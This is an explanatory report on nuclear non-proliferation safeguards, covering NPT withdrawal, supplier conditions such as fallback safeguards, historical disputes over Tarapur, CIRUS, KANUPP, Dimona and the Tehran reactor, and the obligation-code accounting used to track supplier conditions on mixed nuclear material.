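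The UN Security Council has since added a third basis for inspections. In Resolution 1874, passed after North Korea's 2009 nuclear test, the Council demanded that the country retract its withdrawal from the NPT. It also decided that North Korea must abandon its weapons and submit to the terms of a safeguards agreement. This duty does not depend on NPT membership or the supply of technology, but it has not brought the inspectors back either.

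### Iran and the Bushehr power station

Iran may be the next state to leave the NPT. In September 2026, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Later that month, the deputy speaker said parliament would consider a proposal to leave (Israel National News, *Iranian official*, 2026). By mid-November, a senior lawmaker was calling withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

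Iran's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is far from certain. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not leave, on the instructions of more senior officials. He thought Iran should withdraw only if it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could do harm. The Egyptian newspaper فيتو reported his remarks in *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

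If Iran left the NPT, its comprehensive safeguards agreement would end, and there is probably no older agreement on Bushehr, the Russian-built power station on the Gulf coast, that could come back into force. Iran already had comprehensive safeguards when work on the plant began in the 1970s, so the IAEA did not need a separate agreement. North Korea, by contrast, acquired its research reactor before it joined the NPT. Like Iran, most countries that import reactors today buy them as NPT members under comprehensive safeguards and have no item-specific agreement that could take effect if they left.

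Iran's arrangements with Russia may fill part of the gap. In *В МИД Ирана заявили, что инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС "Бушер" проводятся регулярно*, a report for the Russian news service Vesti, Теляшев (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, as saying that inspections at Bushehr take place under both the contract with Russia and Iran's safeguards obligations. If so, Iran's duty to Russia might survive a withdrawal from the NPT, depending on the contract's wording. The IAEA would still need a new agreement with Iran before it could inspect.

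Inspections have continued at Bushehr, the only Iranian site inspected in the latest quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran is still a member of the NPT, so it is still obliged to admit inspectors to sites other than Bushehr.

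The supplier's involvement is one possible reason. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, had 25 specialists at the plant in August and hoped to have 100 on the project by the autumn, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). Two other possible reasons are that Bushehr was undamaged and that a power station with Russian staff on site is a poor place to hide anything. We can't tell from one plant which of these reasons matters most.

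The Tehran research reactor may have better protection than Bushehr. By 1989 Iran had a project agreement under which Argentina would supply fuel enriched to about 20 per cent. If Iran's comprehensive agreement follows the model text on this point, its promise not to put that fuel to military use was never suspended, and the safeguards in the project agreement should revive if Iran leaves the NPT. The promise and the safeguards would cover only a small part of Iran's nuclear programme, and would not apply to enrichment plants that Iran built without accepting any supplier's conditions.

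### What nuclear suppliers ask for

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the IAEA circulates as INFCIRC/254, are meant to cover countries in Iran's position. Under them, a supplier should sell nuclear items to a country without nuclear weapons only if that country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The recipient should also promise that, if that agreement ends, it will bring into force a new one with the IAEA covering the supplied items and anything it produces or processes with them. Specialists call this *fallback safeguards*. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and recipient should work out their own verification measures. A recipient that refuses those measures should let the supplier take back the supplied items and any items derived from them.

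The guidelines also ask suppliers to require their consent before a recipient retransfers the most sensitive items, such as reprocessing equipment or weapons-usable material. Some conditions also cover plants that the recipient copies from supplied technology. If a supplier believes a recipient has broken its undertakings, the suppliers should consult promptly and consider suspending deliveries while they do so. They can then agree on a response, which may include ending nuclear trade with that recipient.

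One weakness of fallback safeguards is that the recipient has only promised to make an agreement in the future. After leaving its treaties, it must still negotiate and sign one, probably during the crisis that made it leave, and it could delay for years without refusing. North Korea's 1977 agreement, by contrast, needs no new signature. Suppliers could get the same advantage by having the buyer sign an item-specific agreement at the time of sale and suspending it immediately, so that it would revive if the comprehensive agreement ended. This would add paperwork for an event that will probably never happen, but the buyer is much more likely to sign before it has the reactor.

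The Group's guidelines are not legally binding. The Group is an informal arrangement, as McGrath and Savvidis note in *UNSC Resolution 1887 Part 2*, and the recipient has no obligations to it. A guideline takes effect only when a supplier state puts it into its export law and obtains the matching promise from the recipient, or when a company writes it into a contract. The members can also make exceptions, as they did in 2008 when they waived the comprehensive safeguards requirement for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT.

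Whether Iran owes anyone fallback safeguards at Bushehr depends on the Russian-Iranian agreements, not just on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The Group added its fallback terms in the 2000s, and Russia took on the plant in the 1990s, so the original deal may well lack them. Russia could have added them later, when it agreed to supply fuel.

### Resolution 1887 and the proposals for withdrawing states

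In September 2009, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1887, which encouraged suppliers to make it a condition of sale that the recipient return nuclear items if it terminated or withdrew from its safeguards agreement, or if the IAEA's Board found that it was not complying. The Council also urged suppliers to require that safeguards continue on supplied items, and on nuclear material made with them, after the recipient's safeguards agreement ended.

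McGrath and Savvidis trace this language to Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The Council's version is usefully broader because it also covers a recipient that cheats without ending its safeguards agreement, provided the IAEA's Board finds it in non-compliance. But suppliers can ignore the advice, because the Council only "encouraged" the first condition and "urged" the second.

Several governments wanted to go further. Ford describes a 2008 paper in which the United States and South Korea called on all states to stop nuclear cooperation with any country that left the NPT. They also sought the elimination or return of nuclear material that the country had acquired as a member. Germany proposed restricting such material and technology to peaceful use. Luxembourg proposed keeping all of a departing state's existing nuclear facilities and materials under IAEA safeguards, presumably including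 those it had built itself.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the NPT, proposed in 2020 that the Security Council adopt a general, binding resolution before the next withdrawal. The resolution would place the most sensitive plants in any state that withdraws under "irreversible" safeguards and ban the use of previously safeguarded material for weapons. He also suggested that the Nuclear Suppliers Group make irreversible safeguards a condition of export.

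According to Ford, Resolution 1887 was the only one of these ideas to lead to action. He blames Russia and China in particular, and says China kept the Council from acting on North Korea's withdrawal until North Korea's first nuclear test three years later. Many non-aligned states also object to anything that makes withdrawal harder, because they already see the NPT as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons.

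Ford wants to deter nearly all withdrawals, but he concedes that there is something odd about changing a treaty's terms after governments have ratified it with an exit clause. This is a strong objection to Luxembourg's proposal, and it counts somewhat against Goldschmidt's binding resolution. It is much weaker against a supply condition, because the buyer accepted the condition to get the item and can still leave the NPT as long as it keeps honouring the condition.

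### Does a departing state have to give anything back?

Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, disputes the claim that a state leaving the NPT must dismantle or return what it received, arguing that general international law imposes no such duty. He relies on Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which releases a departing state from further performance but preserves any rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before then. Joyner reasons that a state that received a reactor through its NPT membership acquired a right to the reactor in this way, and so keeps it. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to Carlson among others, that some duties under a comprehensive safeguards agreement survive withdrawal.

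Joyner's argument is stronger where the NPT and a comprehensive agreement are the only sources of the duty of peaceful use. An opponent could reply that Article 70 protects obligations as well as rights, so a state that received a reactor in exchange for a promise of peaceful use can't keep the reactor without the promise. But if the general promise in the NPT survived because states had acted on it, withdrawal would release them from very little. The model comprehensive agreement also expressly lasts only as long as the state's NPT membership.

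NPT members and the Security Council agree that a state that leaves the treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and responsibility in international law includes a duty to make reparation. In principle, reparation might include returning what the state obtained. Joyner doubts that this duty would help much in practice, because it is hard to say which states were injured or what would repair the injury. Whether a state violated the treaty can also be disputed. Ford says that North Korea violated the NPT, while Joyner thinks that its known conduct before 2003 arguably broke only its safeguards agreement.

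The IAEA's statute also lets the Board call for the return of materials and equipment that a member received through the agency's assistance if the member fails to correct a breach. But leaving the NPT does not by itself trigger this power, and it is awkward to use against a state that has also left the agency, as North Korea did in 1994.

Joyner makes an exception for states that have separately promised to return certain items, or to keep them under safeguards after leaving the NPT. Those promises continue on their own terms. He seems to overlook this exception when he predicts that an Iranian withdrawal would end all cooperation between Iran and the IAEA. The project agreement for the Argentine fuel should still require at least some cooperation, even if Iran refused it in practice.

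The safe course for a supplier is therefore to put the duty into the supply agreement before delivery. After a withdrawal, only the Security Council could impose a new duty without the state's consent, and Joyner believes that even the Council cannot order a state to rejoin the NPT. Others think its powers are broader, and Resolution 1874 came close to such an order. Even if the Council has that power, any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. A supplier negotiating a sale needs only the agreement of the buyer, which still wants the goods.

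## What happened to supplied nuclear items when the supplier relationship broke down?

A buyer that accepts lasting conditions to get a reactor may see them differently once the supplier stops delivering. India did, and argued with the United States for about three decades over the conditions attached to Tarapur, a power station near Mumbai. Canadian reactors in India and Pakistan, Norwegian heavy water in Israel and an American reactor in Tehran led to similar disputes, with very different results.

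### Tarapur: fuel in exchange for controls

General Electric built Tarapur's two reactors, which began operating in 1969. The United States and India had agreed on the terms in 1963, and the text appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, and India promised to run the station only on that uranium or material produced from it. India also accepted safeguards, ruled out any military use, and agreed not to send the supplied items abroad without American consent. It could reprocess the spent fuel at home only if both governments determined that safeguards would work at the reprocessing plant. If India broke the safeguards terms and did not correct the breach, the United States could demand the return of the reactors and the nuclear material.

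The agreement had a thirty-year term and no survival clause. Article VI recorded an unsettled disagreement. India stated that it accepted controls on the reactors, as distinct from the fuel, only because the reactors would run exclusively on American fuel. The same sentence noted that the United States took a different position.

In 1971 the IAEA took over inspections at India's Tarapur plant from the United States under a three-way agreement, which listed the plant's two reactors and about 83 tonnes of uranium. That agreement was to last only as long as the 1963 US-India agreement, and any party could end it sooner on six months' notice. The IAEA Board adopted its policy of tying safeguards to the life of the supplied items two years later, too late to apply to Tarapur.

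In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor separate from the Tarapur station. The United States kept supplying fuel to Tarapur after India promised to use it only for the station's needs. But the 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act made wider safeguards a condition of supply after a grace period, and India refused to accept them unless every other state did, including the nuclear-weapon states.

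In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that it could not license two pending shipments of fuel to India, about 38 tons in all. President Carter overrode the commission in June, and the Senate narrowly declined to stop him. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, defended the decision in Senate hearings published as *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). He testified that India had kept its side of the 1963 agreement but would consider itself bound only while the United States kept supplying fuel. He warned that if supplies stopped, India might reprocess the spent fuel, leave the safeguards agreement and ignore the American veto over transfers.

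Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that this was blackmail, with more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in the spent fuel as the hostage. He also thought that the United States would have no rights left once the agreement expired in 1993, so further shipments would only postpone the problem.

### Does a supplier's breach release the recipient?

India argued that under the 1963 agreement it had accepted controls, and given up the freedom to buy fuel elsewhere, in exchange for a guaranteed supply. It said that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, it could not hold India to those commitments. General treaty law supports part of this argument, because a serious breach by one party to a bilateral treaty allows the other to suspend or end it. The 1978 Act did not excuse a breach, because a state cannot rely on its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. Christopher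 himself described the shipments as part of "our obligations under the supply agreement".

According to *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, the State Department replied that lasting controls are inherent in peaceful nuclear cooperation. On this view, the duties to use supplied items peacefully and allow inspections stay attached to those items, whatever happens to later deliveries.

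The American reply is convincing for fuel that had already arrived, which by 1980 came to more than 200 tons. If a cutoff freed that fuel from controls, India would keep it without the conditions on which the United States had sold it. India's own reservation in Article VI also tied only the reactor controls to exclusive American supply. India had a better case for being free to buy fuel elsewhere, and at least an arguable one for ending controls on the reactors. But the agreement had no survival clause, which left room for the wider claim that a cutoff also freed the delivered fuel. No court ever ruled on that claim, and the International Court of Justice could hear the case only if India consented.

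India and the United States also disagreed about reprocessing. In 1980 the IAEA agreed to safeguard a reprocessing plant at Tarapur, and India argued that it therefore no longer needed American approval to reprocess Tarapur's fuel there. The 1971 text supports the American position, because it transferred inspections to the IAEA but left the two governments' other rights unchanged, including the right to take part in the decision on reprocessing.

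### France takes over, and the agreement expires

In 1982 the United States and India avoided a confrontation by bringing in France. They waived their mutual rights to supply and receive fuel, and France agreed to complete the deliveries within the framework of the 1963 agreement. This removed India's main grievance. All the controls stayed in place, so the United States kept its rights under them without having to export anything. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argues that the arrangement may have violated the 1978 Act, since France was in effect performing an American contract.

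The arrangement did not settle what would happen when the agreement expired in 1993, and India maintained that all obligations would end with it. The 1987 article estimated that Tarapur's spent fuel would by then contain about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 225 bombs. It noted that fuel shipped in 1987 would stay in the reactor until 1992 and then need about a year to cool. On India's reading, the plutonium in that fuel would be free of controls as soon as it became usable. The article concluded that the thirty-year term must limit only the promise to supply fuel, since the United States would never have agreed to a sale that left India free to make weapons from the fuel later.

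That argument is more persuasive about what the United States wanted than about what the two governments wrote. Article X sets the term of the whole agreement, and the 1971 agreement ties the IAEA's inspections to that term, which would be odd if everyone expected the duties to last longer. The State Department could answer that the 1971 agreement had only suspended America's own inspection rights, so they would revive when that agreement ended.

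French supply ended in October 1993, when the agreement expired. India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium* quotes R. R. Subramanian, an Indian defence analyst, urging the government to do as it liked with the spent fuel. The government instead exchanged letters with the IAEA to cover the gap and then concluded a new agreement, which took effect on 1 March 1994.

The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) is stricter than the agreement it replaced. It covers all the nuclear material previously under safeguards and later generations of material made from it. It expressly prohibits use in any nuclear explosive device, and it lasts until safeguards have ended on every item, unless both parties agree to end it sooner. India accepted an obligation to the IAEA that was tied to the items, after denying that it owed one to the United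 States. India kept part of its earlier position, because the new agreement covers facilities only while they contain or handle such material. The agreement gives the United States no consent rights.

India probably kept the station under safeguards largely because it needed fuel. A new supplier would have been reluctant to send uranium to a station where safeguards had just ended. In August 1994 the IAEA and India extended the safeguards agreement to cover fuel from another supplier state (IAEA 1994), and China and later Russia supplied the station.

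India did not reprocess the spent fuel and the United States did not take it back, so it stayed where it was. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) says it had been accumulating for nearly forty years. India had yet to build the plants in which the 2010 arrangement allowed reprocessing. The reactors have also lasted longer than the negotiators expected. World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid* (2026) reports that both were running again in June 2026 after a long refurbishment, and that the Indian regulator has cleared one for another ten years. That reactor could still be operating 43 years after the supply agreement expired.

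### The same argument in 2008

When India negotiated its present cooperation agreement with the United States, it still had "bitter memories of Tarapur", according to Outlook India's *The Heart of the Matter*. It would accept permanent safeguards on its civilian reactors only in return for assured fuel. The agreement links the two demands. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), India takes the fuel assurances into account before promising safeguards "in perpetuity".

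India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA has the same ambiguity. The preamble to the *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) calls reliable access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" of India's consent, and includes the same undefined "corrective measures" as the cooperation agreement. In *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards*, Rust (2008), a former State Department official, pointed out that American law requires safeguards to continue even if the United States cuts off fuel in response to an Indian nuclear test, but thought India could read the safeguards agreement as allowing it to remove parts of its civilian programme from inspection.

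Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its Board that the agreement met the agency's standards and had no end date. But he also called the preamble an integral part of the agreement and mentioned the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a party from a treaty. Rust took this as support for India's reading. The doctrine fits this case poorly because it normally requires a change the parties did not foresee, and these parties had written the possibility of a fuel cutoff into the preamble.

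The phrase "corrective measures" gives India a better argument for ending inspections, but the agreement's main text limits that argument. Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications* explains that the termination rules rely on the IAEA Board's 1973 policy, so India would struggle to free imported fuel from inspection. Its claim would be stronger for reactors it built itself and voluntarily placed under safeguards, expecting foreign fuel.

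### CIRUS: a peaceful-use promise without inspectors

Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor to India in the 1950s, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised both countries that it would use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes. Neither arrangement put the reactor under international inspection or settled whether a "peaceful" nuclear explosion was allowed. In 1970 the United States gave India a note ruling out any explosive use of American material, but the note alone could not add a condition to a finished sale.

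India called its 1974 test peaceful, and its ambassador in Washington claimed that the device was entirely Indian. The State Department at first supported that account but later withdrew its support. It admitted that the reactor had started up using only American heavy water, though it still held that nobody could conclusively trace the plutonium in the device.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argues that India's promise to Canada remained in force because Canada was responding to India's conduct and had not itself broken the agreement. It also calculates that about eighteen-nineteenths of the heavy water in the CIRUS reactor was still American after 23 years, because so little was lost each year, so the United States could claim that the same share of the plutonium had to be used peacefully. Both claims are reasonable, but they had little practical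 effect because, without inspectors, neither supplier could establish what India was doing with the plutonium. India kept the reactor running until 2010.

### KANUPP: inspections continue in Pakistan

Canada also built KANUPP, a power reactor in Karachi that started up in the early 1970s. Pakistan had promised peaceful use, and a 1969 agreement between Pakistan, Canada and the IAEA put the reactor under the agency's safeguards. After India's test, Canada demanded stricter terms from its customers. Pakistan refused, and in 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel, heavy water and spare parts.

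Unlike India, Pakistan did not argue that its supplier's cutoff released it from its obligations. After Canadian supplies stopped, it learned to make its own fuel for the KANUPP reactor and kept admitting IAEA inspectors, whose right to inspect the reactor did not depend on who made the fuel. Inspection was difficult because KANUPP could take new fuel while running, so inspectors had to keep count of many small fuel bundles. In 1981 the agency warned that it could no longer rule out a diversion with the equipment it had. Pakistan resisted extra cameras and counters before accepting them. The reactor ran until 2021, some 45 years after the cutoff. Pakistan meanwhile made material for its bombs in other plants that were not under safeguards.

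### Norway's heavy water in Israel

In 1959 Norway sold Israel twenty tons of heavy water, which went into the reactor at Dimona, and it sold another ton in 1970. Israel promised peaceful use and gave Norway the right to inspect. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Answer a Fabrication* adds that Norway could take the water back if Israel refused an inspection. Ynet reports that the agreement ruled out Norwegian supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), in which Norway's Foreign Ministry insisted on its right to inspect. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*, Norway had used that right only once, in 1961. The reactor was finished two years later.

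Norway stopped checking on the heavy water it had supplied to Israel, though no quarrel had ended the supply relationship. That changed in 1986, when the technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed details of weapons work at Dimona. The fullest account of what followed is the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, by the director of a group that campaigned for Norway to act. Norway asked Israel to let the IAEA inspect the water. Israel refused, arguing that the agency was biased and that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from other stocks. In 1988, Israel offered to show Norwegian officials about nine tons of heavy water at a site other than Dimona, without guaranteeing that it was Norwegian. Negotiators initialled the deal, but it collapsed after the chairman of the Norwegian parliament's foreign relations committee opposed it.

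In April 1990 Israel agreed to sell 10.5 tons of heavy water back to Norway. It said the rest had been lost in operation, but the Wisconsin Project calculated that Israel still had about eight tons more. Israel never let anyone inspect the plutonium it had made with the water. Norway's right of return therefore worked for some of the heavy water, partly because it can be shipped in barrels, but not for the plutonium, which mattered far more.

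### The Tehran research reactor

In the 1960s the United States supplied Iran with the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor, and highly enriched fuel for it. Iran promised peaceful use and accepted IAEA inspection, first of the reactor and then of all its nuclear material under the comprehensive safeguards agreement of 1974. After the 1979 revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel, including some that Iran says it had already paid for. Iran complained about the lost fuel but did not treat the cutoff as ending its safeguards duties, which by then came from the NPT. Argentina later converted the reactor to run on less enriched fuel, which Argentina also supplied.

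Inspections of the Tehran Research Reactor continued, but between 1988 and 1993 Iran irradiated uranium there and separated a small amount of plutonium without telling the IAEA, which learned of the work only a decade later. When the reactor's Argentine fuel began to run low, talks on a replacement failed, and in 2010 Iran started enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent itself, saying the reactor needed it. Iran may well have wanted to enrich to that level anyway, but the fuel shortage gave it a civilian reason that was hard to dismiss.

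### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

A third-party inspector seems to have made the most difference. The IAEA was already inspecting Tarapur, KANUPP and the Tehran reactor when American or Canadian supplies stopped, and it could continue without the supplier. CIRUS had no inspector. In Norway's case, the supplier had kept the right to inspect for itself, and after not using it for 26 years, Norway first had to ask permission.

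Precise wording gave suppliers only limited protection. India could use the vague promise at CIRUS as an excuse, and could cite the expiry clause at Tarapur to argue that its obligations had ended. But Israel refused an inspection even though Norway's rights were fairly clear. Continued need for supplies helps to explain India's choice in 1994, but it can't explain why Pakistan kept admitting inspectors to KANUPP after learning to make its own fuel.

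Whether a supplier had kept its own promises affected the argument over India's obligations more than it affected what happened to the supplied items. Canada had kept its promises over the CIRUS reactor but could not stop India from using the plutonium. The United States broke its promise to fuel Tarapur, yet the fuel there stayed under safeguards. The cutoff still did damage, because it gave India a reason, a generation later, to accept safeguards only if its fuel supply was assured.

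These few well-known cases cannot give a compliance rate, since disputes attract attention and a country that keeps its promises for forty years rarely does. Inspectors may also deserve less credit than the comparison suggests, because India and Pakistan had other ways to get bomb material. Breaking safeguards at Tarapur or KANUPP would have brought them trouble for little gain. A recipient whose only source of plutonium was under safeguards would have faced a much harder choice.

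## How are supplier conditions tracked once nuclear material is mixed?

When Norway asked Israel to let inspectors see its heavy water, Israel replied, among other things, that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from any other. Uranium raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys uranium in Australia, then pays for conversion to a gas in Canada, enrichment in France and reprocessing in Britain. Plants along the way mix the Australian uranium with uranium from other countries.

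Suppliers' conditions attach to quantities in an account, not to particular atoms, so all *obligated material* needs an *obligation code*, an accounting label that records whose conditions apply to it. Under rules like these, Israel's reply would have been irrelevant, because Israel would have had to account to Norway for about twenty tons of heavy water, less normal losses, wherever the original molecules had gone.

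### Equivalence and proportionality

Two accounting rules apply. Under *equivalence*, when obligated material loses its separate identity in a process, the obligation passes to an equal quantity of material of the same quality. Under *proportionality*, when an operator mixes obligated material with other material and then processes or irradiates the mixture, the obligated share of the output equals the obligated share of the input. Proportionality determines how much of the output falls under each supplier's conditions, but only if the supply agreements cover that output.

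The requirement of equal quality prevents companies from moving a supplier's conditions onto less useful material. Enrichment leaves behind *depleted uranium*, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium and is of little use in a bomb. Without the requirement, a company could move Australia's label from a tonne of enriched uranium to a tonne of depleted uranium and truthfully report that a tonne was still under Australian conditions. The requirement restricts relabelling but not ordinary use. UK government guidance allows operators to blend low-enriched uranium or burn it in a reactor, even though both can lower its quality. Two governments can also agree to accept a poorer substitute.

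Suppose a utility sends 160 tonnes of natural uranium for enrichment, 40 per cent of it under Australian conditions and 60 per cent under Canadian ones. The enrichment plant produces roughly 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for fuel and 140 tonnes of depleted uranium. The utility uses the fuel in a power reactor, and the spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium.

| Stage | Total | Australian-obligated | Canadian-obligated |
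|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium sent for enrichment | 160 tonnes | 64 tonnes | 96 tonnes |
| Enriched uranium for fuel | 20 tonnes | 8 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium left over | 140 tonnes | 56 tonnes | 84 tonnes |
| Plutonium in the spent fuel | 200 kg | 80 kg | 120 kg |

If Australia and Canada both have a consent right over reprocessing, the utility needs Australia's approval for 80 kilograms and Canada's for 120. Nobody has to identify which plutonium atoms came from Australian uranium.

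Shares are a little harder to calculate when uranium of different enrichments is blended, because they depend on whether the accounts measure total uranium or only uranium-235. Suppose 10 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium enriched to 3 per cent is mixed with 5 tonnes of Canadian-obligated uranium enriched to 5 per cent. Australia's share is two-thirds by total uranium, but only about 55 per cent by uranium-235, because the Australian batch contains 300 kilograms of that isotope and the Canadian batch contains 250. British accounts use uranium-235 for enriched uranium, which is sensible because that isotope is why the material is a concern. They use the total mass of the element for natural uranium, depleted uranium and plutonium.

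The same proportions apply to losses. Some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and a physical stocktake usually differs slightly from the books, a difference accountants call *material unaccounted for*. Each supplier's balance takes its share of both, so an operator can't assign a whole loss to the supplier with the least strict oversight.

### One quantity under two suppliers' conditions

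Services such as enrichment can add conditions, just as sales can. If the enrichment plant in the example were in the United States, the fuel would come under American conditions as well as Australian or Canadian ones. The British system records these conditions with single letters: S for material under the agreement with Australia, C for Canada, A for the United States, T for Australian uranium enriched in the United States, and D for Canadian uranium enriched there. A British utility would then record the 80 kilograms of plutonium under T and the 120 kilograms under D.

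Giving each combination its own letter means that every kilogram has exactly one code, so the amounts under each code add up to the physical stock, as the rules require. The suppliers' claims add up to more than the stock because they overlap. Australia would have conditions on 80 kilograms, Canada on 120 and the United States on all 200, for a total of 400 kilograms of claims on 200 kilograms of plutonium. Where two suppliers' terms differ, the holder has to satisfy both, so in practice it follows the stricter terms.

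### The American system

The United States keeps its accounts in a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Obligation Codes* lists the codes in use. For a shipment, code 31 means the material is under conditions from Australia, 32 means Canada and 87 means both. Code 77 covers material under conditions from Australia, Canada, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) and Japan that has also passed through a particular type of enrichment plant.

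This label replaced an earlier American one, used from 1979, which Hembree and Myers describe in *Obligations Accounting*. The earlier label consisted of four two-character codes for countries or organisations. Some obligations did not fit any of the four slots, and the label did not work well for material that was obligated because of the equipment that had processed it. The replacement shows only whose conditions apply now, not the material's history. When the government introduced the new label, it gave each facility an opening balance, which the facilities have added to and subtracted from since.

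A facility that ships obligated uranium reports the code and the amount on a standard form within a day, and the recipient has ten days to report its receipt. NMMSS then lowers the shipper's balance and raises the recipient's. It also adjusts balances for changes on site, such as plutonium made and uranium burned in a reactor, radioactive decay and normal losses. Staff check the reports against notices from foreign governments and ask the facility about any discrepancies. By the early 2010s, staff were sending monthly inventories to Australia, Canada, Euratom and Japan. At the end of 2012, American facilities held 54 tonnes of plutonium under Australian conditions and 156 tonnes under Canadian ones.

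Most of the errors that Hembree and Myers list are mundane, such as a missing code, the wrong country or the wrong quantity. In *Foreign Obligations*, Martyn writes as someone who has to file the reports and complains that there are too many codes. Facilities delay their periodic reports while they reconcile each code separately, and correcting a document later causes trouble for both the fuel maker and the utility. Martyn also found that fungibility, the principle that batches are interchangeable, was "not always accepted". Some facilities had to wait for the physical uranium to arrive before they could pass on its obligation.

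Labels also change when material crosses a border. European uranium with no foreign conditions becomes Euratom-obligated (code 33) when it arrives in the United States, because Europe supplied it. American conditions are dropped from the label on arrival, since the United States does not owe obligations to itself. Converting between national codes loses some detail. Japan uses separate codes for American material received before and after the 1988 agreement between the two countries, but NMMSS puts both under code 34. Anyone who needed to know which agreement applied would have to consult the Japanese records.

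### Pools

British operators can keep their accounts at two levels of detail. Under *obligation code accounting*, the operator lists each code separately in its reports on every *material balance area*, a zone where it measures all material entering or leaving. Under *pool accounting*, it may treat all equivalent material in one or more of these areas as a single stock. The operator removes the code when material enters the pool and assigns a code again when material leaves.

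A pool might hold 100 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 30 tonnes came in under Australian conditions, 20 under Canadian conditions and 50 under none. The operator can process any drum in the pool. If it sends out 10 tonnes as Australian, Australia's balance falls to 20 tonnes, regardless of where the uranium in those drums came from. Regulators approve each pool individually, sometimes after consulting the supplier. They normally separate pools by the type and form of material, so that plutonium still inside spent fuel does not share a pool with plutonium ready for use.

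Pooling saves a lot of paperwork, but while the material is pooled, nobody can tell which drums are Australian. This matters more for security than for a right of return, which any equivalent quantity can satisfy. Guards can't give extra protection to only the Australian part of a pool, so an operator's safest course is to guard the whole pool to the standard of the most demanding supplier.

### Moving labels without moving uranium

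A company can also transfer an obligation without moving the uranium, which is called an *obligation exchange*. In an example from Hembree and Beacom, one American facility transfers to another the Australian obligations on 500 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Canadian obligations on 75 kilograms. The first facility files the usual shipping form with the action code X, and the second accepts with the code Y.

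The second facility must already have at least 575 kilograms of matching uranium with no foreign obligations, because the transferred obligations must be assigned to material already there. Regulators generally approve an exchange if they would have approved the physical shipment. When one of the facilities is abroad, NMMSS flags the entry as an error until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Department of Energy agrees to the exchange.

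Exchanges avoid the cost and risk of transporting nuclear material just for accounting purposes. They can also simplify an inventory. A utility with a little Australian-obligated uranium in each of several fuel elements can move the whole obligation to one element, so that it has only that one to report on.

The practice became controversial in 1988, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German nuclear firm Nukem had used "flag swaps", or exchanges of labels, to avoid asking for Australia's consent. Australia required its consent before anyone enriched its uranium above 20 per cent. The magazine also alleged that the two had laundered South African uranium in the same way and had exchanged Australian uranium for "phantom" material that did not exist.

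John Kerin, the Australian minister responsible, replied that Euratom had met the relevant conditions. After the exchange, American safeguards covered the uranium enriched above 20 per cent, and Australian safeguards covered an equivalent amount of other material. The exchange took place entirely within Euratom, as the agreement allowed, and Euratom was free to buy South African or Namibian uranium and use it in exchanges. Nobody had substantiated the claim about phantom material.

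An Australian Senate committee later examined the affair and a wider complaint from Friends of the Earth Sydney that actual atoms of Australian uranium ended up in French and British weapons programmes. The committee concluded that it would take "a good deal more evidence" to show both that equivalence was a loophole into military programmes and that governments should abandon it.

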